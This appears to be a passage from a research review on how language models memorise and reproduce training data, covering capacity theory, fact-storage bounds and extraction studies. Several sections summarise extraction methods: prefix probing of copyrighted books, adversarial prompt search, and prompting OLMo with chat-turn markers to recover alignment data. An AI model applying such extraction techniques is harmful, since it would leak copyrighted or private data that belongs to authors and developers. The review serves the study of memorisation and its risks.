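Prediction 6 assumes that training adds bits to predictable and unpredictable texts at a similar pace. Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* that it does not, at least for random strings. They trained Pythia, Phi and Llama 2 models on single strings of 1,024 letters, 100 times each. The strings used between two and 26 different letters.

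At first, the models learned which letters occurred and guessed among them, which gave much better accuracy on strings made from only two letters. Once the models began to memorise the order of the letters, their accuracy became higher on strings with larger alphabets. Strings using 13 or 26 different letters were the first that models could predict perfectly, while Pythia 1B and Phi 2.7B never fully memorised those using two or four. A string using 26 letters contains about 4,800 bits and one using two letters contains 1,024, so the models stored nearly five times as much information in fewer passes. The same happened when all the strings used 26 letters and the researchers lowered the entropy by making the letter "a" more common.

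One likely reason is that a model must identify its position in a string before it can recall what comes next. Picking out one of 1,024 positions takes 10 bits. The model needs the last ten letters to get that much information if the string uses only two different letters, but two or three are usually enough if it uses 26.

In the Delft master's thesis *Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models*, Álvarez Lucendo (2026) turns this idea into a general theory. Álvarez Lucendo claims that how quickly a model memorises a sequence depends on how hard the sequence is to identify from its opening, not on how much information it contains.

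In the thesis's first experiment, small models trained on 250 Wikipedia sequences and 250 random ones, each 100 tokens long. When the random sequences consisted of ten different digits, the models memorised Wikipedia first. When the random tokens came from a vocabulary of 10,000, the models memorised the random sequences first, which is the opposite of what compressibility alone would predict, because these sequences contain far more information.

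A more careful experiment kept the amount of information constant. Álvarez Lucendo built five data sets of 2,000 sequences, each with a 240-bit random opening followed by a 350-bit random continuation. At one extreme, the openings had 120 tokens from a vocabulary of 4, and at the other, they had 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,024. The models had to learn only the continuations, which were the same in all five data sets. The models learned the continuations faster when the openings had fewer but more distinctive tokens. With a vocabulary of 4, any two sequences have a one-in-four chance of sharing the token at a given position, so a model has to combine evidence from many positions to identify the sequence. One or two tokens are usually enough when the vocabulary is 1,024.

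Other experiments in the thesis are less convincing. Álvarez Lucendo generated continuations by rules of increasing complexity. In the simplest data set, each token depended only on its position and the token before it, while in harder ones it also depended on a token somewhere in the opening. Models memorised the simpler data sets first, as the theory predicts. However, with a vocabulary of 100 and continuations of 50 tokens, a table of at most 5,000 entries specifies the simplest rule, while the harder rules can need hundreds of thousands. The harder data sets therefore contained more information to store as well as less obvious cues. They also had much more varied three-token sequences, a related problem that Álvarez Lucendo notes. A further set of experiments, in which the model had to combine one, two or three tokens from the opening, has the same weakness.

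The theory's predictions have not yet held for ordinary language. Adding a unique token to the opening of Wikipedia sequences, or translating the openings, made no visible difference to how fast models memorised them. Models also learned 100 sequences and nine paraphrases of each about as fast as 1,000 unrelated sequences. Álvarez Lucendo suggests that ordinary prose has so many features that identify a sequence that adding or removing one hardly matters, but acknowledges that the theory may not extend to natural text. The models had only 6 million and 24 million parameters.

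The thesis concerns the address part of the value-per-bit formula, not the content part. The formula gives every text a 20-bit address, but the results suggest that some addresses are much harder to learn than others of the same length in bits. Because there was plenty of spare capacity, the experiments show how fast the models learn, not which texts they retain when space runs out.

In *Beyond Frequency*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that the opening also matters for real text. They took about 10,000 sequences from a public list of text that Pythia models can extract, then inserted, deleted, replaced or shuffled tokens in the prompts. They measured recall as the share of adjacent token pairs in the original continuation that the model reproduced. This share fell by about 0.6 for sequences the model had memorised and by 0.01 for the others. Recall of the other sequences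 was already low and had little room to fall, which makes the contrast less striking.

The study's main claim is that about 79% of memorised sequences have low redundancy, meaning that they are hard to predict from their context. This would contradict the idea that models memorise compressible text more easily, but the figure is weak evidence for either side. Zhang and colleagues took every sequence from a list of text that Pythia models can extract, so the figure does not show whether low-redundancy text is more common among memorised sequences than in the corpus as a whole. The direction of the result is also unclear, because they conclude in the abstract that more redundant content is more memorable, and more varied text gets a higher redundancy score under the formula as printed.

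### Recited, reconstructed and recollected text

A single rule linking compressibility to recall may fail because models reproduce text for several different reasons. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, divide reproduced text into three types:

- **Recited** text has at least six duplicates in the corpus. Much of it is website boilerplate, liturgy and software licences.
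- **Reconstructed** text follows a simple template, such as a repeated phrase or a rising series of numbers. A model can complete it without having seen it.
- **Recollected** text is everything else, which means sequences with few duplicates and no obvious template.

The researchers applied these categories to every sequence that the deduplicated Pythia models could continue exactly for 32 tokens from a 32-token prompt. Recited text was the majority at every model size. Recollected text grew fastest, from 4.49% of the total in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.34% in the 12-billion-parameter one. The amount of reconstructed text barely changed, so even the smallest model could follow most of the templates. The growth in recollected text fits prediction 1, that larger models retain passages with fewer copies in the training data.

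Prashanth and colleagues tried to predict which sequences a model would memorise, using features such as the number of duplicates, the rarity of the tokens and the length of the sequence under Huffman coding, a simple form of compression. A separate statistical model for each of the three categories predicted memorisation better than a single model for all the text, so the same property can matter in one category and not in another. A predictable prompt made recitation more likely, and rare tokens made recollection less likely.

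Prashanth and colleagues counted only exact reproductions, whereas Morris and colleagues counted stored bits. This difference explains why the finding about rare tokens seems to conflict with that of Morris and colleagues, whose most memorised sequences were full of them. A rare token takes many bits to encode, so it increases both how much a model can store about a sequence and how much it must store to recite the sequence.

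The threshold of six duplicates came from a related pattern. Among sequences with few duplicates, those the model reproduced had much lower perplexity than those it did not, and the difference was greatest at six. Among heavily duplicated sequences, there was almost no difference. This is roughly what prediction 6 implies, since predictability matters less once there are enough copies for the model to store almost any text. However, the evidence is partly circular, because the perplexity comes from the trained model itself and memorising a text lowers its perplexity.

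Recollected text is the most puzzling category because the models reproduced it after very few exposures. Much of it was legal or religious writing, which would be expected to have many duplicates. Prashanth and colleagues suggest that these sequences are slight variants of common texts, such as a less common translation of a Bible verse. If the variant differs from the familiar version in four words, and each takes ten bits to specify, the model needs to store about 40 bits instead of the whole verse.

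The surprisal in prediction 6 should therefore take into account the other texts the model has stored and the general patterns of the language it has learned. Huffman length and token entropy cannot do this when researchers calculate them from one sequence alone. By those measures, a rare translation of a psalm is no more compressible than a stranger's email of the same length, although a model that has already stored the psalm in other translations has far less new information to store.

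## What can be extracted from released models

Most of the models trained on planted passages have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Released models can be much larger, and their developers chose the training data for other purposes. Outsiders usually don't know how often a passage occurs in that data, so released models give a rougher test of the predictions. However, the test involves real books and full-scale training.

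### Size, copies and prompt length

Most later work starts from the measurements by Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They studied GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. They drew roughly 500,000 sequences of 50 to 500 tokens from the training data, sampling so that heavily duplicated text was as well represented as rarer text. They then gave each model all but the last 50 tokens of each sequence and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced those 50 exactly.

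The extractable share of sequences rose by 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. It also rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, over a range of 2 to 900, and with prompt length. The largest model completed 33% of the sequences when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450.

As a control, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences, mostly lists of numbers and repeated phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Larger GPT-2 models did no better than smaller ones, so better general prediction can't explain why larger GPT-Neo models completed more.

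These percentages are high because the sample contains so much duplicated text. From a random sample, the researchers estimated that the 6-billion-parameter model could reproduce at least 1% of the Pile. This estimate is within the capacity limit of prediction 2. If the Pile's 825 gigabytes compress as well as Wikipedia did with Llama 2, they take up about 73 gigabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold 2.7 gigabytes, or 3.7% of the compressed Pile.

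The trends for size and copies support prediction 1, but extraction seems to rise more gradually with copies than it would under an ideal allocator. Under the value-per-bit formula, passages with quite different surprisals have similar thresholds, such as seven copies and nine. Extraction should therefore jump from almost nothing to almost everything within a narrow range of copy counts, but it climbed slowly over more than two orders of magnitude. This may be partly because counts of exact repeats leave out near-duplicates. The strict test also makes the rise look more gradual, since some sequences with thousands of copies failed it, many of them because of errors in unimportant characters.

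When Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis on other model families, model size had the same effect, but the effect of copies was less regular. T5, a family trained to fill in missing words, recalled sequences with 138 to 158 copies more often than those with 159 to 196, because the first group was mostly blank space, which is easy to predict. In models with 1.5 billion parameters, removing exact repeats from the training data cut extraction from 3.6% to 1.2% for sequences that originally had fewer than 35 copies. It made no difference for sequences with more than about 100 copies, probably because near-duplicates survived.

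The largest discrepancy came from OPT, a family of models trained on a deduplicated collection that overlaps with the Pile. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters reproduced less of the Pile than the GPT-Neo model with 125 million. The researchers could not separate the effect of deduplication, the obvious explanation, from that of the different sources in the two collections.

*Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) confirms the log-linear trends for model size and number of copies. It also finds that, for passages with few copies, models of every size memorised less as the text's intrinsic dimension increased, which is a measure of structural complexity. This agrees with prediction 6, that models reproduce predictable text exactly before other text. With 10 to 100 copies, however, small models memorised complex passages slightly more often than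 simpler ones.

### Two hundred books

An average over a corpus can hide a book that a model has stored in full. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) therefore measured each book separately. They tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They picked half the books at random, and the other half included well-known titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta, the developer of Llama.

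Their procedure has four steps:

1. Cut the book into overlapping windows of 100 tokens, with a new window starting every ten characters. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000.
2. Run the model once over each window and multiply the probabilities of its last 50 tokens, with sampling limited to the 40 most likely tokens at each position.
3. Count the suffix as extracted if the result is at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.
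4. Calculate coverage, the share of the book's characters that fall within at least one extracted suffix.

The calculation gives the exact probability without generating any text. The table shows coverage for Llama 3.1 70B.

| Book | Coverage |
|---|---|
| *1984* | Nearly all |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 96.3% |
| *The Alchemist* | 49.1% |
| *Beloved* | 12.5% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Under 0.4% |

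About 43% of the *Harry Potter* book lies in suffixes that the model would produce at least half the time, which is far above the threshold. But most of the 200 books had less than 2% coverage, and the researchers could extract only about 0.6% of a random sample of passages from Books3.

The low figures depend partly on the prompt. With prefixes of 800 tokens instead of 50, coverage of *Beloved* rose to nearly 80%. But some stretches of other books could not be extracted at any prefix length tested.

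Llama 3.1 8B memorised much less of the same books than Llama 3.1 70B, as prediction 1 implies. Comparisons between generations of Llama fit the theory less well, because newer versions generally memorised more than older ones of similar size. At a threshold of 1%, coverage of *Harry Potter* was 25% for Llama 1 65B and 91% for Llama 3.1 70B, although Meta trained the newer model on roughly ten times as much text. Dilution alone should have lowered retention. Extra copies of the book in the larger corpus may have outweighed this effect, but nobody outside Meta can check whether the number of copies changed.

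### Books in commercial chat models

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised well. The table shows their results for the first *Harry Potter* book, which count only long passages that closely matched the original.

| Model | Longest near-verbatim block | Share of the book recovered |
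|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9,070 words | 76.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6,658 words | 95.8% |
| Grok 3 | 6,337 words | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 821 words | 4.0% |

The settings differed between models, so the table cannot be used to rank them by how much they store. GPT-4.1's figure is low because it refused to continue after the first chapter. Most runs on other books recovered 10% or less. Grok 3 produced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, which is still about 3,700 words. None of the four models got past the opening of Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*. When the models' wording diverged from a book, they often kept to its plot and characters.

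A chat model's failure to recite a text is weak evidence that the text is not stored in its weights. *ParaPO* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B largely reproduced 16.0% of a set of book snippets, compared with 1.2% after general instruction tuning, the additional training that turns a base model into an assistant. This tuning was not designed to remove books, so it probably changed how the model responds to a snippet more than what it had stored.

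### The cost of storing one novel

The first *Harry Potter* book has about 80,000 words, or roughly 105,000 tokens. In Xu and colleagues' planting experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model needed about 4 bits per token for book passages it had seen once. At that rate, the novel's exact wording takes up about 420,000 bits, or 53 kilobytes.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 70B can hold 252 billion bits. Storing the novel takes 1/600,000 of that capacity. If all 200,000 books in Books3 were as long and as hard to predict as the novel, storing them would take about a third of it.

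One novel therefore takes little space to store, and *Sandman Slim* would not need much more than *Harry Potter*. The two books differ in how much storing them lowers the training loss. The training data also contains 15 trillion tokens of other text, and the weights have room for less than 1% of the total. If the value-per-bit formula is right, the model should keep *Harry Potter* and drop *Sandman Slim* because *Harry Potter* occurs far more often in the training data.

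### How much fame explains

Widely quoted passages provide the clearest evidence that fame matters. Cooper and colleagues report that Microsoft's Phi 4 did not train on whole copyrighted books, but they extracted four short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* from the model. These were famous quotations that Coates had included, among them verses from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. The seven largest models in the study, from four developers, had all memorised the same two passages of *Beloved*. Both contain lines that many websites quote.

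Quotation explains isolated peaks in memorisation better than it explains memorisation of a whole book. Llama 3.1 70B has memorised nearly all the sentences in *Harry Potter* that move a character from one room to another, which few people quote. Most of the repeated text in the training data must therefore come from complete copies of the book.

The planting experiments allow a rough guess at how many copies that would take. Xu and colleagues' 8B model reached comparable recall with 64 copies in 83 billion tokens. If the threshold is a fixed share of the corpus, as dilution experiments suggest, the same model would need about 11,600 copies in 15 trillion tokens. A 70B model would need perhaps a twelfth as many, or roughly 1,000, using the exponent that Gu and colleagues measured for factual recall. This estimate extrapolates far from small models and could easily be wrong by a factor of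 ten in either direction. Still, it suggests that a handful of pirated editions would not be enough, unless large models learn much more from each exposure or the developer repeated the books during training.

Llama 3.1 70B had 49.1% coverage of *The Alchemist*, compared with 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B. The models are similar in size, and the book is equally famous in all three cases, so fame cannot explain the differences. The likely causes are differences in training data, the number of passes over it and training methods, but none of the developers has published enough detail to separate their effects.

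Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, a very famous book, but this may not be a counterexample, because the model had to continue from its own output for thousands of words. An early departure from the text could have kept it from reaching most of the book, even if the weights stored it.

Duplication in the training data remains the best explanation for why famous books stand out, and the planted passages show that repetition has this effect. For the books themselves, the evidence is only correlational. Cooper and colleagues chose many of the popular titles because they expected duplication to matter, and they had no count of how often each book appeared in the training data.

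### What exact and greedy tests miss

In their study of near-verbatim extraction, Cooper and colleagues measured how much the exact, greedy test misses. They tested OLMo 2 32B on passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in its training data and allowed up to five token edits in the near-verbatim tests.

| Test | Greedy output matches | Probability of a match is at least 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.61% | 1.42% |
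| Up to five edits | 1.62% | 2.57% |

Relaxing both requirements raised the extraction rate more than fourfold. Rates for unseen articles stayed close to zero throughout, so chance matches under the looser criteria do not explain the increase.

The bottom right figure required a new method because reliably estimating a probability of one in a thousand by sampling can take about 100,000 attempts per passage. The new method keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then adds up the probabilities of the finished ones within five edits of the original. It takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples and gives a lower bound, because the search discards some acceptable variants.

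Exact matching also understates the effect of model size. For *The Great Gatsby*, allowing edits added 76 passages to the extractable set of Llama 2 7B and 1,606 to that of Llama 2 70B. For 1,289 of those 1,606 passages, the exact text had a probability of zero because at least one of its tokens was not among the 40 most likely. The difference was often as small as the spacing around a dash. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the model may have trained on several editions. If so, the training data would contain many copies of the words but only a few of each edition's punctuation, and a model that stored the most valuable bits first would recall the words better than the punctuation.

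Even a generous extraction test detects only part of what the weights contain. In the matched comparison of old and new books by the same authors, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage in the unseen book. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the novel was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts, or 18.7% with small edits. The model showed practically no memorisation of *Killer Instinct*, another novel in its training data, by either standard. The gap between the two measures for *The Da Vinci Code* is what partial storage would produce, as in the planting experiments.

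### Completing text that was removed

Extraction tests can also mistake a completion for memorization when the passage was not in the training data. To test this, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected the 50-token sequences that these models could complete from the first 25 tokens. They then deleted every exact occurrence of those sequences from the corpus and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences.

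When the researchers also deleted passages that matched a sequence only in part, the figure fell to about 1%. Most of the surviving completions therefore came from text the exact filter had missed, such as near-duplicates and shorter overlapping pieces. Others followed simple patterns, such as counting. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, reports that many of the memorised sequences were software licences and other boilerplate, which often exists in many slightly different versions.

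Liu and colleagues then produced the effect on purpose. In one variant, they fine-tuned a model on fragments of a text, each too short to count as a match under the usual definitions. The model could complete the text word for word, although no long stretch of it had appeared in the training data.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues object that a text with near-duplicates in the corpus is effectively part of the training data, so these results do not make extraction unreliable evidence of memorisation. The objection is sound for the 40%, but accepting it means that a long exact match shows only that the weights contain the information in a passage, not which document supplied it or whether any single document contained the whole passage.

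### Counting the tokens in a prompt

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, propose a test that does not depend on a passage's own opening. An automated search looks for the shortest prompt, which may be gibberish, that makes the model output the text exactly under greedy decoding. The adversarial compression ratio is

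number of tokens in the text / number of tokens in the shortest prompt.

A passage counts as memorised if the ratio of its length to that of the shortest prompt that produces it is above 1, on the reasoning that the weights must have supplied whatever the prompt left out. The search may miss the shortest prompt, so the measured ratio is a lower bound.

Almost half of a set of famous quotations passed the test with Pythia 1.4B, as did some sentences from Wikipedia. No random strings passed, nor did any sentences from news articles published after the model was trained. Larger Pythia models compressed more of the quotations, which agrees with the evidence from ordinary extraction.

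Morris and colleagues object that limiting the length of the prompt does not separate memorisation from generalisation. Schwarzschild and colleagues concede that a prompt to count from 1 to 1,000 yields a very high ratio of output length to prompt length, but they exclude such cases because they are concerned with creative writing.

Ordinary language can cause the same problem. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues applied the test to Llama 2 13B and found a prompt shorter than the text for a well-known line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found one for a remark of similar length by the basketball player Jalen Brunson, made in 2026, long after the model's training ended.

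Counting tokens instead of bits makes such false positives possible. A token chosen freely from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry 15 bits, while a token of ordinary prose needs only about 3 under a good model. Twenty tokens of prose therefore need about 60 bits, and four tokens of gibberish could in principle supply them to a model that was not trained on the text. Existing searches are far less efficient than that, as their failures on recent news show, but a better search or a more capable model would get closer.

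Schwarzschild and colleagues mention a possible remedy: replacing the threshold of 1 with the compression that a model not trained on the text achieves on it. The threshold would then be higher for predictable text than for unpredictable text, which would bring the test close to the definition of unintended memorisation.

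## What survives when the wording is lost: facts, meaning and style

According to prediction 5, models lose a passage's wording before its meaning and style, because many texts state the same fact or share a style, but few contain the same sentence. Facts are the easiest part of meaning to test, since a question about a fact can have a single right answer.

### Facts never seen and facts stored badly

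A model can get a factual question wrong because the fact was never in its training data, or because the fact was there but left too little information in the weights. Wang and colleagues prove a limit that separates these two causes. They consider N questions, each with one of K equally likely answers, where knowing one answer gives no clue to any other. A learner sees the answers to M of the questions, keeps at most B bits about them, and then answers a random question from all N.

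On the N − M questions it has not seen, the learner can only guess, so it is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K. For the M facts it has seen, the limit follows from the rate-distortion formula for K equally likely symbols:

1. A memory of B bits holds at most B bits of information about the M answers.
2. The learner's replies depend on those answers only through the memory, so they cannot contain more than B bits about them either.
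3. Replying to M independent questions with an average error rate of D takes at least R(D) bits per question, so R(D) cannot exceed B/M.

Let δ(r) be the lowest error rate possible with r bits per fact, which is the same formula read in reverse. The average error over all N questions is then at least

(M/N) δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N)(1 − 1/K).

The first term is the error from compression, and the second is the error from missing facts.

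Suppose each fact has ten possible answers and the memory holds 160 bits. With 50 facts, each gets 3.2 bits, slightly less than the 3.32 needed for perfect recall, and the lowest possible error rate is 0.011. With 500 facts, each gets 0.32 bits and the error rate is at least 0.653, compared with 0.9 for guessing.

### A few exact facts or many unreliable ones

These error rates assume shared storage, in which every fact the learner has seen gets an equal share of the memory. Under selective storage, the learner would keep 48 facts exactly and guess the rest. The table compares the two methods for 5,000 possible questions.

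| Facts seen | Error on seen facts, shared | Error on all questions, shared | Error on all questions, selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| 500 | 65.3% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| 5,000 | 83.1% | 83.1% | 89.1% |

Using 160 bits to store 48 facts exactly gives about 43 more right answers than guessing. Spreading the same 160 bits over all 5,000 facts gives about 345 more than guessing. This is possible if the encoder and decoder agree beforehand on a list of 2^160 random answer sheets. A typical sheet gets 10% of the answers right, but the best one gets about 17%, and the memory only has to store that sheet's position on the list, which takes 160 bits.

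The better method depends on the distortion measure. Wang and colleagues count wrong answers, and the first fraction of a bit about a fact reduces errors the most, so spreading memory evenly works better. Log loss falls by one bit for every bit stored about any of these facts, so the two methods do equally well if addresses take up no memory. Selective storage does better on a test of verbatim recall, because one wrong token can make a passage fail. Language models train on log loss, so the theorem does not imply that they will spread their memory evenly.

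Neither method produces anything like gist. In this theory, a learner that stores a fact with too few bits still gives a definite answer rather than a vague one, but the answer is wrong more often.

Gist corresponds more closely to the theory's treatment of related facts. Wang and colleagues consider base facts that each settle ten questions, as a birth year settles someone's age in ten different years. With 500 base facts covering all 5,000 questions, 160 bits allow an error rate of 65.3% instead of 83.1%. Content that answers many questions reduces error more per bit, which is also the reasoning behind prediction 5.

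### Loading adapters with random facts

Wang and colleagues looked for these effects in real models by training LoRA adapters on invented facts, each linking a random name to a digit from 0 to 9. Every fact appeared in two sentence templates. They made ten passes over the data when training adapters for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The number of trainable weights in an adapter is proportional to its rank. The table shows the error rate on direct questions.

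| Adapter rank | 512 facts | 2,048 facts | 8,192 facts | 28,672 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.2% | 11.8% | 70.4% | 88.4% |
| 16 | 3.2% | 4.7% | 38.2% | 86.2% |
| 64 | 2.1% | 3.0% | 10.5% | 71.2% |

Errors rose with the number of facts, and larger adapters held more facts before they failed, as the theorem predicts. Three models with 30 to 32 billion parameters followed the same pattern at rank 16, with error rates of 29% to 43% on 8,192 facts. Two were from the Qwen3 family, and the third was a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason.

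A shortage of space is a less convincing cause when the results are examined in detail. After a correction for lucky guesses, the rank-4 adapter retained the equivalent of about 1,780 facts when it trained on 2,048, and about the same number when it trained on 8,192. Ideal shared storage would have raised the second figure to about 3,250, so these two results look more like selective storage. But when the adapter trained on 28,672 facts, the figure fell to about 510. An ideal learner would never retain fewer facts after training on more, because it could ignore the extra ones.

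The adapter probably had plenty of capacity. Given the dimensions of Qwen3-8B, a rank-4 adapter in the layers that Wang and colleagues chose has about 3.1 million weights, while 28,672 random digits contain only 95,000 bits. Guo and Li measured 0.17 bits per trainable weight for rank-4 adapters on a smaller Qwen model, but even at that rate the adapter could store more than 500,000 bits.

Training was also short, with each fact appearing only 20 times, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's models had reached only half their peak capacity after 100 exposures. A likely explanation is that updates for some facts disturbed what the adapter had stored about others, and training ended before it could relearn them. Wang and colleagues caution that rank is only a stand-in for memory, and that optimisation also affects how many facts an adapter can hold.

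The error rate was lower when questions shared underlying facts, but the reduction was smaller than the theory implies. When about 2,870 base facts supported ten questions each, the error rate was 56.3%, compared with 86.6% for the same number of questions about independent facts. If only the number of base facts mattered, the rate would have been between 8.3%, the rate for 2,048 independent facts, and 44.7%, the rate for 8,192.

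### Reworded questions

The adapters recalled a particular wording of a fact more easily than the fact itself, which is the opposite of what should happen if models keep meaning longer than wording. The table gives the DeepSeek model's error rates on direct questions, paraphrases of them, and questions that expressed the relation between name and digit differently. The last column is for names that were not in the training data.

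| Facts | Direct | Paraphrased | Relation reworded | Unseen names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 3.5% | 15.2% | 19.4% | 88.9% |
| 2,048 | 5.2% | 19.6% | 23.8% | 90.1% |
| 8,192 | 33.4% | 57.1% | 62.6% | 89.7% |
| 28,672 | 84.6% | 87.8% | 89.1% | 90.2% |

Even with only 512 facts, paraphrasing the question raised the error rate more than fourfold. Direct questions retrieved nearly all the digits, so the digits were in the weights, but retrieval depended partly on the question's wording. This counts against the idea that a model extracts the meaning of a text and stores that first. It is weaker evidence against prediction 5, which applies when a meaning recurs more often than any one wording of it. Each fact had just two wordings, and both recurred in every pass.

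Fine-tuning may be part of the cause. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites evidence that models generalise much worse from facts they learn in fine-tuning than from facts in the prompt, and that fine-tuning a model on "A is B" does not teach it "B is A". But pre-training can have the same weakness. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) describes an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li in which adding paraphrases to the pre-training data raised recall of biographical facts from 9.7% to 96.6%. Adding questions and answers about some of the facts during pre-training also improved recall of others, but adding them during instruction tuning did not. Studies disagree about how much paraphrases help in general.

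In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), researchers inserted passages containing invented facts into the pre-training of OLMo 7B. Right after the model trained on a passage, its probability of completing a fact correctly rose most when the test used the original wording, less when the test reworded it, and least when the model had to combine several facts. These gains shrank as training continued on other text.

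Released models' recall of facts from ordinary training also depends on wording. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same questions about people and things under different names. Pythia 12B correctly identified David Guetta as a DJ, but identified Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, as an actor. In a preliminary test of that model, changing the name turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, in 23.7% of cases. Small spelling changes did much less harm than aliases and abbreviations.

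For models with public training data, Nishida and colleagues also counted how often each name occurred in that data. Among equally common names, accuracy was higher when the person or thing appeared more often under all its names combined. For names that Wikipedia uses as article titles, the frequency of the name itself made almost no further difference. The correlations are weak, at most about 0.2, but they suggest that mentions under one name help a model answer questions that use another. Facts in these models are therefore partly independent of wording, plausibly because the training data repeats them in varied forms.

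Storing a fact separately for every wording takes a lot of computation. *User as Engram* (2026) ran a small test of a method for writing facts about a user into a model's weights. When an edit was tied to one phrasing, the model answered 10 of 20 reworded questions. Covering all 20 took five times as much computation per fact.

### Why an efficient memory accepts false statements

A memory for facts must also distinguish true statements from plausible false ones. Guo and Li treat this as membership testing. The memory receives a statement from a vast set of plausible ones and returns a confidence between 0 and 1 that the statement is on a list of true ones. Their theorem, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers the case where true statements are a tiny fraction of the whole set. The minimum memory per true statement, in bits, is

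KL(μ_true ‖ μ_false),

where μ_true is the distribution of confidence scores among true statements and μ_false is the distribution among false ones. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the first distribution differs from the second. It is zero if they are identical, in which case the memory is useless and takes no space.

Guo and Li apply the theorem to log loss, with one limit on the average loss for true statements and another for false ones. When a memory has too little space, giving doubtful statements middling scores turns out to be wasteful. Suppose some false statements have a score of 0.4 and no true statement does. That score already distinguishes them from the true statements, so lowering it to 0 takes no more bits. After every such change, the only false statements with scores above 0 are those that share a score with true ones.

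In the optimal arrangement, all true statements and some false ones share a single high score. By the log₂(1/ε) formula for addresses, a memory of 5 bits per true statement gives one false statement in 32 that score. Raising the confidence threshold cannot remove these errors, because any threshold that rejects these false statements also rejects every true one. If the set of plausible statements is unlimited, no finite memory can eliminate these errors.

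To test the theory, Guo and Li trained small transformers to recognise a list of 15,145 random 15-letter strings. As predicted, some unlisted strings scored as high as listed ones. The results did not fully match the theory, because scores for both groups spread out when training gave little weight to the listed strings. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B to recognise 10,000 numbers, using either random 13-digit numbers or real ISBNs, which identify books. The separation between listed and unlisted numbers corresponded to 14% to 22% more bits than the minimum for the error rates achieved. The familiar patterns in real ISBNs made no visible difference to this margin.

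The theorem explains how a model can be equally confident in true and false statements even if its training data contains no errors. It does not cover gist. The proof treats all plausible statements alike, so the model is no more likely to accept a false statement that resembles a true one than any other false statement.

### Training data recovered by meaning

Comparing longer texts by meaning requires a different measure from comparing facts. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) used such a measure to study alignment data, the curated examples that developers use to improve abilities such as following instructions, solving mathematics problems and behaving safely. They prompted OLMo 2 13B with only the markers that open a user's turn in a chat. Developers introduce these markers late in training, so the markers tend to make a model produce text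 that resembles its alignment data. They then searched the 939,000 examples from one stage of the model's training for the closest match to each output.

Barbero and colleagues found that almost none of 100,000 outputs counted as memorised by edit distance, with a common threshold of 90% similarity. They also used an embedding model, a network that converts texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Far more outputs counted as memorised on this measure, with a threshold of 0.95 out of 1. They estimate that string matching undercounts the recoverable data by at least a factor of ten.

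In one case, the output and the training example both ask for 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432 and give the same correct answer and nearly the same worked solution. The embedding score is 0.986, but the string similarity is only 0.699, partly because the four wrong options differ. Storing four arbitrary four-digit numbers like these takes about 53 bits and doesn't help predict other text, so a good compressor would drop them early. A model that can do the calculation needs almost no storage for the correct answer.

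A high embedding score is weaker evidence of memorisation than a long exact match, because a model that has learned what such problems look like can write new ones that score well. Baseline scores are also high. When the researchers prompted the model with only a general start-of-text marker, the closest match still scored 0.857 on average, compared with 0.892 for the full chat opening. Comparing the outputs with similar examples left out of training would show how many matches above 0.95 occur without memorisation.

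The outputs preserved much of what made the original data useful. Barbero and colleagues trained OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 of them in place of the original examples. The model scored 60.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 61.2% for a model trained on the originals. But on a test of following instructions, it scored only 50.3%, compared with 66.2%.

They also found that the model was much more likely to reproduce an alignment example if its earlier training data contained similar ones. Different versions of the same reasoning problem seemed to have the same effect. Both findings suggest that the retained content came from many texts, not just the matching example.

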